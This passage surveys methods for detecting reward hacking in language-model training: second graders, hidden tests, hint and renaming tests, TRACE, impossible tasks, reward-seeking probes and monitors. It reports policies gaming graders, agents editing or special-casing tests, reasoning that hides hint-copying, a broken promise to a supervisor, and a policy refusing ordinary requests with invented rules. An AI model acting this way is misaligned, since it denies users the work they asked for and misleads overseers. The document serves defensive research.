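Researchers can test for overfitting by scoring the policy on new prompts with the same grader, and can test whether the policy has been exploiting that grader by scoring the same outputs with a different one. The table shows what each combination of results suggests, assuming the mix of prompts and the scoring rules haven't changed.

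| | A different grader also scores the training outputs higher | A different grader doesn't score them higher |
|---|---|---|
| The training grader's scores rise on new prompts | Improvement that carries over, or a weakness that both graders share | Exploitation of the training grader that also works on new prompts |
| The training grader's scores don't rise on new prompts | Overfitting: better answers to the training prompts only | A trick tied to the training prompts, such as memorised test answers |

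If the prompts and the grader change at the same time and the new score stays flat, the cause could be either overfitting to the training prompts or exploitation of the training grader. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) avoids this problem by having the policy answer unfamiliar prompts every 20 steps and grading each answer twice, once with the training judge and once with a stronger judge from another model family.

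A gap between two judges' average scores at one checkpoint is weak evidence of reward hacking, because one judge may give higher scores in general. The change in the gap during training is more informative. Suppose the training judge's average rises from 0.60 to 0.80. If the other judge's average rises from 0.50 to 0.70, the gap stays at 0.10 and the whole gain has transferred. If it rises only from 0.50 to 0.55, the gap grows to 0.25, and 0.15 of the 0.20 gain has not transferred.

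### New prompts with the same grader

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny. A Dafny program comes with a formal specification, and an automatic verifier tries to prove that the program meets it for every allowed input. The model got a reward of 1 for a proven program and 0.1 for one that compiled but failed verification. Tan trained it on 618 tasks and held out another 265 for validation.

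Validation reward rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 at step 430. Over the next 70 steps, training reward rose from 0.595 to 0.752 while validation reward fell to 0.539. Tan reads this as a sign of overfitting. The fall in validation reward is weak evidence by itself, since a score based on one answer to each of 265 tasks has a standard error of about 0.03. The widening gap between the two rewards is stronger evidence, although the training rewards are also noisy because each step covers only 16 tasks.

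Some held-out tasks also had weak specifications, which the validation reward couldn't reveal because it came from the same verifier. In one task, the specification required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 earned full reward. In another, the specification included a function that computed the answer, and the policy called it. Tan found these cases by inspecting outputs for five validation tasks, which is too few to estimate how much of the 0.581 came from such shortcuts.

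Tan then used a language model to filter out tasks with unfaithful, revealing or trivial specifications, and trained again. Validation reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The new tasks also came from more sources and required a different output format, so the drop from 0.581 doesn't measure how much the first policy had hacked.

### Hidden tests and stricter execution

For code, a second grader can be a stricter version of the first. Tan defines "strict success" as passing the verifier without changing the specification or using commands that switch off parts of the proof. The "hack rate" is the share of passing programs that fail this stricter standard. If a policy replaces the requirement "the list is sorted" with "true", its program passes the verifier but is not a strict success. The program that always returns 0 still counts as a strict success, because it meets the weak specification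 without changing it.

Hidden tests can catch programs like that one. Developers withhold some tests from both the grader and the policy, then run them on programs saved from early and late checkpoints. Suppose the grader's acceptance rate rises from 40% to 70%, while the share of accepted programs that fail the hidden tests rises from 5% to 20%. The share of all programs that pass both the grader and the hidden tests then rises from 38% to 56%, which accounts for 18 of the 30 percentage points gained. The other 12 could come from exploits, ordinary bugs or mistakes in the hidden tests, and someone needs to read a sample of the failures to find out which.

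Hidden tests need to check different things from the visible ones. In the sum_squares task, the program that only adds up the list would still pass a hundred hidden tests like [1, 5, 9], because the task's squaring and cubing rules leave every entry in those lists unchanged. It would fail a single test with a list that the rules do change, such as [2, 1, 1, 2].

Better tests don't help if a program can interfere with them. A stricter check copies only the submitted code into a fresh environment, restores the original test files, blocks access to the network and confirms that the expected number of tests ran. A program that overwrites the test function or exits with a success code before the tests start would then fail.

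Hidden tests also lose their value if developers add them to the reward or repeatedly use them to choose checkpoints. Training or checkpoint selection then starts to favor policies that benefit from the hidden tests' mistakes too.

### One judge in training, three in evaluation

Open-ended answers can't be checked with hidden tests, so the second grader is usually another language model. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the training judge marked as met.

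Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, and the others used GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger judges from different model families (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same answers as the training judge with the same rubrics, so any disagreement came from the judges. The answers covered 300 held-out prompts per subject. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B had agreed on 92% in both subjects.

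When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, part of the gain carried over to the panel's scores. The table also gives the medical policy's scores on HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians.

| Training step | Panel reward, medical | Panel reward, science | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.302 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.353 | 0.293 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.357 | 0.291 |
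| 450 | 0.360 | 0.353 | 0.277 |

The training judge's reward kept climbing until the last checkpoint or the one before it. By the panel's scores, the medical policy gained 0.133 in the first 250 steps and then lost 0.019, so the later rise in training reward brought no improvement in those scores. After step 200, the policy lost about a fifth of its gain on HealthBench (the paper's text gives a quarter, but its table gives 19%). The medical policy trained with the stronger judge reached 0.319 on HealthBench at step 350 and still had 0.316 at step 450.

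To see what the policy was learning at each stage, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these that all three panel judges reject:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

With the weaker judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The researchers treat these rates as lower bounds because a rejection has to be unanimous.

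Some of the increase may come from the measure itself. Answers vary between checkpoints, so the judge will credit some criteria for the first time by chance. Once real progress slows, a larger share of new credits will be mistaken, even if the policy hasn't found new ways to exploit the judge. But the training reward kept rising while the panel's reward stayed flat, so this can't explain the whole pattern.

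The judges made three kinds of error, in roughly equal proportions. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, such as listing two symptoms when the criterion required three. They credited claims that an answer only implied, and they accepted statements that were on the right topic but didn't make the required point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in almost the same proportions.

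When the researchers repeated the medical run with larger policies (14 and 32 billion parameters) and the weaker judge, panel reward was higher, but the exploitation rate again climbed by about 25 points. They ran each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

### A cheaper signal for when to stop

Using three large models to check every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a measure that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers per question, and compared the probability the policy assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without the rubric as it would with it.

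In all four main runs, this measure closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of it. This works because the policy already wrote good answers when it could see the rubric. On medical questions, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when the model could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. The measure therefore uses information from the rubric's text that isn't in the training judge's verdicts, but any flaws in the rubric also affect the measure.

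### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. To separate this problem from judging errors, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the original model's answers with those of the medical policy trained with the stronger judge, first using the rubric and then without it.

The three judges reached a majority verdict both with and without the rubric on 432 of 500 prompts. Of these, they preferred the trained model on 373 (86%) when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 355 (82%) when they didn't.

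| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Criteria that listed things an answer should contain carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%, so adding material was a good way to earn reward. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and made more false claims.

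The size of this reversal depends partly on the instructions for judging without a rubric, which told the judges to count false claims and to mark down a long answer with several errors against a shorter, accurate one. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it favours the original model's style. On HealthBench prompts, where the rubrics give more weight to errors, the reversal was much weaker. Without the rubric, the judges still preferred the original model, but only on 57% of prompts, and the overall rating fell by just 0.24.

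A stronger training judge also reduced the drop in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science questions. Quality still fell, so anyone rescoring a run should collect some judgements made without the rubric, ideally from people who know the subject.

### When independent judges make the same mistake

Even agreement between the training judge and a stronger one can mislead. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as a "gold" judge, whose scores stood in for true quality. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, then trained policies against them. Some of the smaller judges scored immediately, while others reasoned in writing first.

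Policies trained with the non-reasoning judges hacked them. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while the gold judge's score rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, both scores rose, including on held-out prompts. The gold judge's score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. According to the table at the start of this section, this looks like improvement that carries over.

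The researchers read the outputs of a Llama policy trained this way and found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests. When a user asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the policy replied that platform rules forbade writing text of any kind. It then added a line marking the end of the response, a note that the refusal was correct, and an invented rule banning exactly what the user had asked for. The gold judge accepted the invented rule and gave the answer a score of 9. The researchers saw the same strategy throughout more than 100 outputs. The judge's instructions already included warnings about such tricks, and adding more didn't help.

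The training judge was not really independent of the gold judge, because it had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, and this seems to have mattered a great deal. When Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge without that reasoning, it agreed with the gold judge almost as well as before (85.1 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect). But the policies trained with this judge scored well only with it, and not with the gold judge. Comparing the judges on a fixed set of outputs before training would have missed this difference.

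But the trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Policies that started from two Qwen models scored lower, so the trick's success depended on the starting model.

A simple equation explains why comparing judges can't detect a shared weakness. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. The bias can be split into a part that two judges share and a part that is each judge's own:

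score = true quality + shared bias + own bias + noise

Subtracting one judge's score from the other's cancels both the true quality and the shared bias. If quality falls by 1 point and the shared bias adds 3, both scores rise by 2 and the gap between them doesn't change.

Judges from different companies may still share biases. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, each panel member agreed with the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. Against labels from human experts, the panel members scored only about 80 out of 100 on average F1 for "met" and "not met". These are different measures on different answers, and human experts often disagree with each other too, but the figures are consistent with models making some of the same mistakes.

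An independent grader is more useful if it relies on different evidence from the training judge. For example, if the training judge only read the code, the independent grader could run it. For open-ended answers, a person can read a random sample. A human reader would quickly notice that the Llama policy hadn't written the essay it was asked for.

### A benchmark can rise under random rewards

An established benchmark with an exact answer key avoids the problems of language-model judges, but a rising score on one doesn't prove that the policy learned anything from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding answers that matched an incorrect label raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding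 correct answers raised it by 29.1.

Random rewards did not help models from other families as much. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and again saw a clear gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but a Llama model gained little or got worse.

In this experiment, the benchmark score rose but the expected reward did not. If every output has a 50% chance of earning 1, the expected reward stays at 0.5 whatever the policy learns, so the reward curve would be flat apart from noise. The result matters for runs where reward does climb, because developers often cite benchmark gains as evidence that a rise in reward reflects real improvement.

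### Two explanations for the gain

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from random rewards to clipping in GRPO. With a common setting, clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability above 1.2 times its old value or lower it below 0.8 times. If a token starts at 0.90, the upper limit is 1.08, which a probability can't reach, so clipping never limits increases, only decreases below 0.72. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but clipping removes more of the downward pushes on tokens that were already likely, so the policy does more of what it already tended to do. In Qwen2.5, one such tendency is writing code to work through math problems, which correlates with correct answers.

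*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also studies clipping under random rewards and finds that the updates mainly change the policy's entropy. Its researchers believe their training data does not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's.

Wu and colleagues argue instead that the model had seen the benchmark before. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let it continue. It reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the Qwen model's figures dropped to 0% and 2%.

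They then trained the same Qwen model on randomly generated arithmetic expressions that could not have been in its original training data. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, while rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards had helped the model recall answers it had memorised.

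The partial prompts are strong evidence that the model had seen much of MATH-500, but they don't show that the gain under random rewards came from the memorised problems. The clean test supports that link, although it also replaced competition problems with long calculations, where the model's existing habits may help less. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues for memorisation, but its tests treat as leaked any question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of the conclusion.

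The two explanations are compatible, because in both, training mostly brings out something the model already had. Clipping could strengthen whatever the model already does, which on a familiar benchmark could include recalling answers.

A starting score that is too low can also exaggerate the gain. Wu and colleagues found that the usual chat format lowered the untrained Qwen model's accuracy, and that much of the apparent improvement only restored the accuracy it had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better after training should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

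A control run with random rewards measures this effect directly. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, random rewards produced 74% of the gain that correct rewards did, so the correct answers added only 7.7 points. A second training run takes a lot of compute, but developers can get much of the same information by giving the original model its best prompt and testing it and the trained model on problems written after the original model's training data was collected.

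## Changing the task to expose shortcuts

A correct final answer can pass every independent grader even if the policy copied it from the prompt. To test whether a policy depends on a suspected shortcut, developers can remove or falsify the shortcut, leave the rest of the task unchanged, and see whether the reward drops. For example, if they suspect a coding agent of looking up fixes in the version history, they can delete the later commits and rerun the same tasks.

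Researchers should also test a model that never learned the shortcut on the changed task. If that model's score falls too, the change may simply have made the task harder.

### The hint test

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) planted a shortcut in mathematics problems by putting the correct answer at the start of each prompt, where it looked like the problem's number. They trained one 3-billion-parameter model on these prompts and another in a clean environment, then tested both with correct hints, no hints and wrong hints.

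| Model | Correct hint | No hint | Wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with hints | 75.2% | 19.6% | 1.3% |
| Trained without hints | 27.6% | 27.6% | 27.1% |

The first model's score fell by about 56 points when the hint was removed. Giving a wrong hint is a stricter test, because a model that copies hints may still solve some problems without one. This model solved 19.6% of problems without a hint but almost none with a wrong one, so it was copying even on problems it could solve. The second model's steady score shows that the wrong hints did not make the problems themselves harder.

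The first model also did worse without hints than the second, so its high reward during training concealed weaker mathematics.

The model's written reasoning often looked like an honest attempt. One problem asked how many carrots a horse could earn by moving around a chessboard, and the hint was 0. The model worked out a profit of 2 carrots, appeared to check its work, and answered 0. Without the hint, it did not correct itself this way.

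In a programming version, the prompt contained a full solution and an instruction not to use it. One task was to rearrange a number's digits into the next larger number. When the researchers supplied a wrong solution, the model's reasoning still described rearranging digits, but its code solved a different problem.

Wang and colleagues also trained models with a grader that accepted any negative number. One policy worked through a problem, got 115,200, and then answered -115,200, which a grader without this fault rejects.

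A policy can pass the hint test and still be hacking, because it may switch to another shortcut.

### Renaming the objects

Sometimes developers can change the task without running the policy again. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses logic puzzles in which a model is given descriptions of trains and must find the rule for which ones go east. Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "trains with a red car go east". But a grader that only checks whether the answer sorts these trains correctly also accepts "train0 goes east".

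The researchers rename the trains and cars, keep everything else unchanged, and grade the same answer again. The rule about red cars still works, but the answer that names train0 fails. Both grades come from one output, so random variation between samples can't explain a difference between them.

OpenAI's GPT-5-mini produced no such shortcuts at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all the models, 458 shortcuts came from the harder half of the difficulty levels and 40 from the easier half. Some answers hid the list of names inside what looked like a general rule, so a quick reader could easily miss it.

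None of the models trained without RLVR used these shortcuts, but they also differed from the RLVR models in other ways. Helff and colleagues found better evidence that the reward was responsible in a controlled experiment, where they trained one copy of a model with the lax grader and another with a grader that renamed the objects. A gap between the two scores opened midway through training and kept growing with the lax grader, but stayed near zero with the stricter one.

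Developers could plot both scores the same way during a run. But renaming catches only answers that depend on names, and all of this evidence comes from one set of puzzles.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Unlike the hint test, Wang and colleagues' other method, Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation (TRACE), doesn't require developers to know which shortcut to remove. It assumes that exploiting a loophole is usually easier than doing the task, so a hacking policy should be able to earn the reward before it has done much reasoning.

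1. Take a rollout and cut its chain of thought at several points.
2. At each cut, end the reasoning and make the model answer immediately.
3. Sample several answers and average their rewards, using the training grader with whatever faults it has.
4. Plot average reward against the fraction of the reasoning kept, and calculate the area under the curve.

The area is the TRACE score. For mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers at each cut. For code, they generated one program and usually scored it by the fraction of tests it passed.

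Here are two hypothetical rollouts, each cut at five points:

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answer | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.875 |
| Late answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.30 |

With cuts a quarter of the way apart, the area is

TRACE score = 0.25 × (half the first reward + the three middle rewards + half the last reward)

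For the early answer, this gives 0.25 × (0.35 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.45) = 0.875. For the late one, it gives 0.25 × (0.05 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.45) = 0.30. Both rollouts have an average reward of 0.9 with their full reasoning, so we can't distinguish them by ordinary reward.

In one real example, the problem was to count the irregular triangles that can be made from the corners of a cube, and the hint was 24. In its reasoning, the model got −20, rejected it as impossible, and settled on 24 after a "re-evaluation". But when the researchers cut the reasoning off after the first 10%, the model already answered 24.

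Wang and colleagues classify a response as a hack if its TRACE score is above the starting model's average. This is a loose threshold, since some of the starting model's own responses are bound to exceed it.

### Detection results

The researchers compared TRACE with a larger language model that read each chain of thought for signs of hacking. The table gives F1 scores for detecting hacks, where 1 is perfect.

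| Task | Planted loophole | TRACE | Model reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Answer in the prompt | 0.88–0.96 | 0.52–0.76 |
| Mathematics | Grader accepts negative numbers | 0.88–0.96 | 0.39–0.83 |
| Code | Solution in the prompt | 0.59–0.65 | 0.05–0.16 |
| Code | Grader accepts any program containing "else" | 0.59 | 0.46 |

TRACE did well on mathematics but made many mistakes on code. The trained models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and every loophole was planted.

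These comparisons were also fairly easy. The hacks and the honest answers came from different models, so a detector could score well just by telling the models apart. In a more realistic test, a single mathematics model was trained with hints in about a quarter of its prompts. After the model began to exploit the hints, TRACE's F1 score quickly rose above 0.8.

During training, the TRACE score rose sharply when hacking began and stayed flat in the clean run. Reasoning length and KL divergence did not separate the two runs.

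TRACE can also help find an unknown loophole. The researchers divided responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model what could be exploited in one group but not the other. It reported that every problem in one group began with a number, but suggested that the numbers came from textbooks. Someone would still have to notice that the numbers matched the answers. Grouping the responses by the verdicts of the model that read the reasoning did not reveal the loophole.

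### When TRACE can mislead

TRACE needs a starting model that does not use the shortcut. If the model already uses it on some prompts, its average score is too high and later hacks may fall below the threshold. Wang and colleagues suggest setting the threshold on a small set of problems that developers believe to be free of loopholes, but they did not test this.

The shortcut also has to be easier than the task. The researchers made their hints harder to use by replacing numbers with calculations, such as 12 with 3 × 3 + 3. The policy took longer to learn the shortcut but still reached nearly full reward. A coding agent may need many steps to find a leaked fix, and cutting its rollout off before then would make the hack look like slow, honest work. Reading the reasoning may work better in such cases. A 72-billion-parameter model caught 65% of hacks that used a direct hint and 96% of those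 that required three steps of calculation.

TRACE also works only when there is reasoning to cut. In one programming run, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to skip its reasoning and write code that exploited the grader, so TRACE couldn't score it. On multiple-choice questions, a policy may guess from the options and then write a justification, so its answers can come early even without a planted loophole.

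Wang and colleagues expect that penalising high TRACE scores during training would teach the policy to hack only after its full chain of thought, which would make the score useless. They left testing this to future work.

### Can real learning produce early answers?

A policy may learn to answer a type of question without writing out the steps, or it may overfit by memorising the training problems. Either would raise its TRACE score.

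This did not happen in the clean mathematics runs. The honest model's score stayed flat under the main training algorithm and fell under GRPO, which suggests that the policy relied more on its reasoning as it improved. But these were small models on problems chosen to be hard, so a stronger policy on easier problems could behave differently.

*Self-Commitment Latency* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related measure on 50 grade-school mathematics problems. It measured how far into its reasoning a model was when at least four of five forced answers matched its own final answer. A 3-billion-parameter model typically reached this point after 3% of its reasoning when the prompt contained the correct answer, compared with 73% when it didn't. In a randomly chosen pair of runs, one with the answer in the prompt and one without, the run without it reached this point later about 88% of the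 time.

On some easy problems, however, the model committed early with or without a hint. Shen and colleagues therefore treat early commitment as a reason to inspect a response, not as proof of hacking. They also left the hint in the prompt when they forced the model to answer, so the model could repeat it even if its full reasoning had not depended on it. Because they did no reinforcement learning, the experiment doesn't show how the measure changes during a training run.

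To help settle a doubtful case, developers can combine the two tests by removing the suspected shortcut from new problems and cutting the policy's reasoning short. If its early answers are still correct, the policy has probably learned the skill, but if they follow a wrong hint, it is copying.

### Impossible tasks

Developers can also change a task so that no honest solution earns the reward. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this by altering the tests in programming tasks based on SWE-bench Verified and on LiveCodeBench, a collection of short algorithmic problems.

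The "one-off" version changed one expected result. For example, a function had to count certain integers between 10 and 20. The correct count was 2, but the altered test required 3. The "conflicting" version kept the original test and added one that contradicted it. The agent had instructions to put the specification first, so an agent that passed the tests had violated the specification.

Agents passed the tests by editing them or by writing special cases for them. Some changed what "equal" meant in the program so that one value could match two different strings. Others wrote code that counted the test's calls to a function and returned a different result on the second call.

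GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Its rate also depended heavily on the instructions.

| Conflicting tasks | Conditions | GPT-5's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Looser prompt | 92% |
| LiveCodeBench | Strict prompt | 1% |
| SWE-bench | Looser prompt | 66% |
| SWE-bench | Strict prompt | 54% |
| SWE-bench | Strict prompt, with an option to stop and ask for help | 9% |

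The strict prompt told the model to stop and explain if a test was flawed. The loosest prompt told it to both follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible. A model that passes under the loosest prompt still violates the specification, but it follows the instruction to pass the tests, so the pass is weaker evidence of a disposition to cheat.

Hiding the tests cut the pass rate to nearly zero. Most of the remaining passes seemed to come from solutions written broadly enough to handle unexpected tests, so a pass doesn't always mean the agent set out to exploit a particular test.

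*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) later excluded 54 of 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because their altered test files were broken. Some would not compile. Zhong and colleagues had kept an altered test only if both the official fix and an empty patch failed it, but this check missed broken files because every patch fails a test file that can't run. An agent that repaired such a file could be counted as cheating.

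*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) uses 20 small tasks, each with four correct tests and one contradictory test. The researchers restored the original tests before scoring, so a pass indicated special-casing. They also counted edits to the test file as cheating, and recorded whether the agent reported the contradiction or claimed that every test had passed. This separates an agent that openly explains a workaround from one that presents it as a real solution.

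### Why the rate doesn't carry over to ordinary tasks

An honest agent gets no reward on an impossible task, but it can often earn the reward on an ordinary task by doing the work. Suppose a policy solves 80% of ordinary tasks honestly and, when it can't solve a task, finds a successful cheat half the time. It will pass 50% of impossible tasks by cheating, but only 10% of ordinary tasks, where cheats will make up about 11% of its accepted outputs.

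Khalifa and colleagues measured hacking as a share of the solutions that passed the visible tests, because a model that fails everything would otherwise appear not to hack. On impossible tasks every pass is a hack, so that share is always 100% and only the share of all attempts that pass is useful.

Difficulty may also affect cheating differently on impossible and solvable tasks. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible tasks whose original versions were easier. They suggest that agents need to understand a complicated codebase even to cheat in it. *Coding or Cheating?* reports that, across 20 solvable tasks, the harder ones tended to draw hacking attempts from more of the eight models tested. That study counted attempts, while ImpossibleBench counts successful passes, which may explain part of the difference.

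A low rate of reward hacking on impossible tasks also isn't enough to show that a model won't exploit other loopholes. A contradictory test is easy to notice, and a strict prompt includes instructions for handling it, but many real loopholes involve no contradiction.

When judging a training run, developers can learn more from how the pass rate on impossible tasks changes between checkpoints than from the rate at any one checkpoint. They can give an early and a late checkpoint the same impossible tasks with the same prompt, and also test both on the original tasks. If the pass rate rises only on the impossible tasks, training has probably made the policy more willing to cheat. If it rises on both sets of tasks, the policy may just have become better at carrying out a cheat it would have tried anyway.

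Planting an optional shortcut in a solvable task lets the policy choose between solving the task and taking the shortcut. *BAITBENCH* reports hacking rates on machine-learning tasks of 50.9% for GPT-5.4 and 71.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with their native agent software. A prompt that stressed valid methods lowered Claude Opus 4.6's rate by only 5.6 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 10.6. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the same idea to 89 command-line tasks, with planted loopholes that software can detect. Measured hacking rates depend on how tempting and visible the planted shortcut is.

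### Doing the task or pleasing the grader

A policy can produce the right output for a reason that will fail later. In one well-known case, an agent got a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run right. Moving the coin would expose the mistake, because running right would no longer collect it.

A language model could learn the much more general rule of doing whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that follows this rule produces the same outputs as one that is trying to do the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, Apollo Research and OpenAI, July 2026) calls this tendency reward-seeking and measures it by changing what the model believes about the grader and checking whether its behaviour changes to match.

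Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A policy can learn to skip difficult tests without representing graders in general. A reward-seeking policy can also do honest work whenever it predicts that honest work will score well.

The experiment starts with a harmless choice of style in Python, where a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension. The researchers make two copies of the model and train each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learns the reverse. Both copies then do the same programming tasks.

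gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

If a model writes comprehensions 80% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The gap is negative if the model follows users' preferences instead, and near zero if it follows neither. The researchers calculate their main averages with log odds instead of raw rates, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

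The grader's preference and the users' preference have to conflict. If the documents described only the grader's preference, a model trying to please users might assume users wanted the same thing. Early versions of the experiment had this problem.

The documents describe what each side prefers but never show a model acting on those preferences, so the model can't imitate an example. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may not believe them or may recognise that it is being tested. One model reasoned that it should follow the users' preference because graders would reward that.

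Højmark and colleagues tested the method by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one each to favour the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the favoured party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to favour users leaned slightly towards the grader when the two conflicted. The researchers think that version had learned its preference poorly, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

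### Reward-seeking during a training run

The researchers then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more often with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they were not just responding more strongly to any document they had read. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

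A second experiment tested honesty instead of the choice of style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
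|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. If developers had tested the late checkpoint only while it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it would have looked more honest than the early one.

Training on exploits can also increase reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to edit their test files during reinforcement learning. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the gpt-oss-120b version, compared with 33 for the original model. For the Kimi K2.5 version, it was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The invented documents never mentioned the exploits, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit tests.

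Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in this gap could be an early warning of reward hacking during a run, but they have not tested this. A large gap doesn't show that any of the outputs that produced a reward curve are wrong, because a reward-seeking policy does the intended task when the grader is accurate.

With an unfamiliar model, a gap near zero is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that the model isn't seeking reward or that the new beliefs did not take hold. The researchers had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and models sometimes failed to use the new beliefs on more complicated tasks. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training also comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks.

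## Using automated monitors on all outputs

Reading samples and altering tasks both leave most of a training run unchecked. An automated monitor can check every rollout as training goes on and flag the ones that look like reward hacking. Suppose 25 rollouts in a batch of 25,000 contain a hack. Someone who reads 50 random rollouts has about a 5% chance of seeing one, while a monitor that catches 90% of hacks would flag about 22.

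Developers can also plot the share of rollouts that a monitor flags beside reward. If reward climbs from 0.4 to 0.7 while the flagged share rises from 4% to 25%, they know which steps and prompts to examine first. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes tracking flags across training steps to spot new behaviours. A flat flag rate is harder to interpret, because the policy may not be hacking or the monitor may be missing the hacks.

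Most monitors judge each rollout separately, so unlike CHERRL's log-reading agent, they can miss a habit that becomes suspicious only as it spreads.

### What a monitor can read

| Material | Possible evidence of a hack | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | A program that returns memorised test answers | A copied fix can look the same as an original one |
| Actions | A command that opens later commits | The purpose of an action may be unclear |
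| Chain of thought | A plan to make a checking function always return "true" | The policy may not write its plan down |
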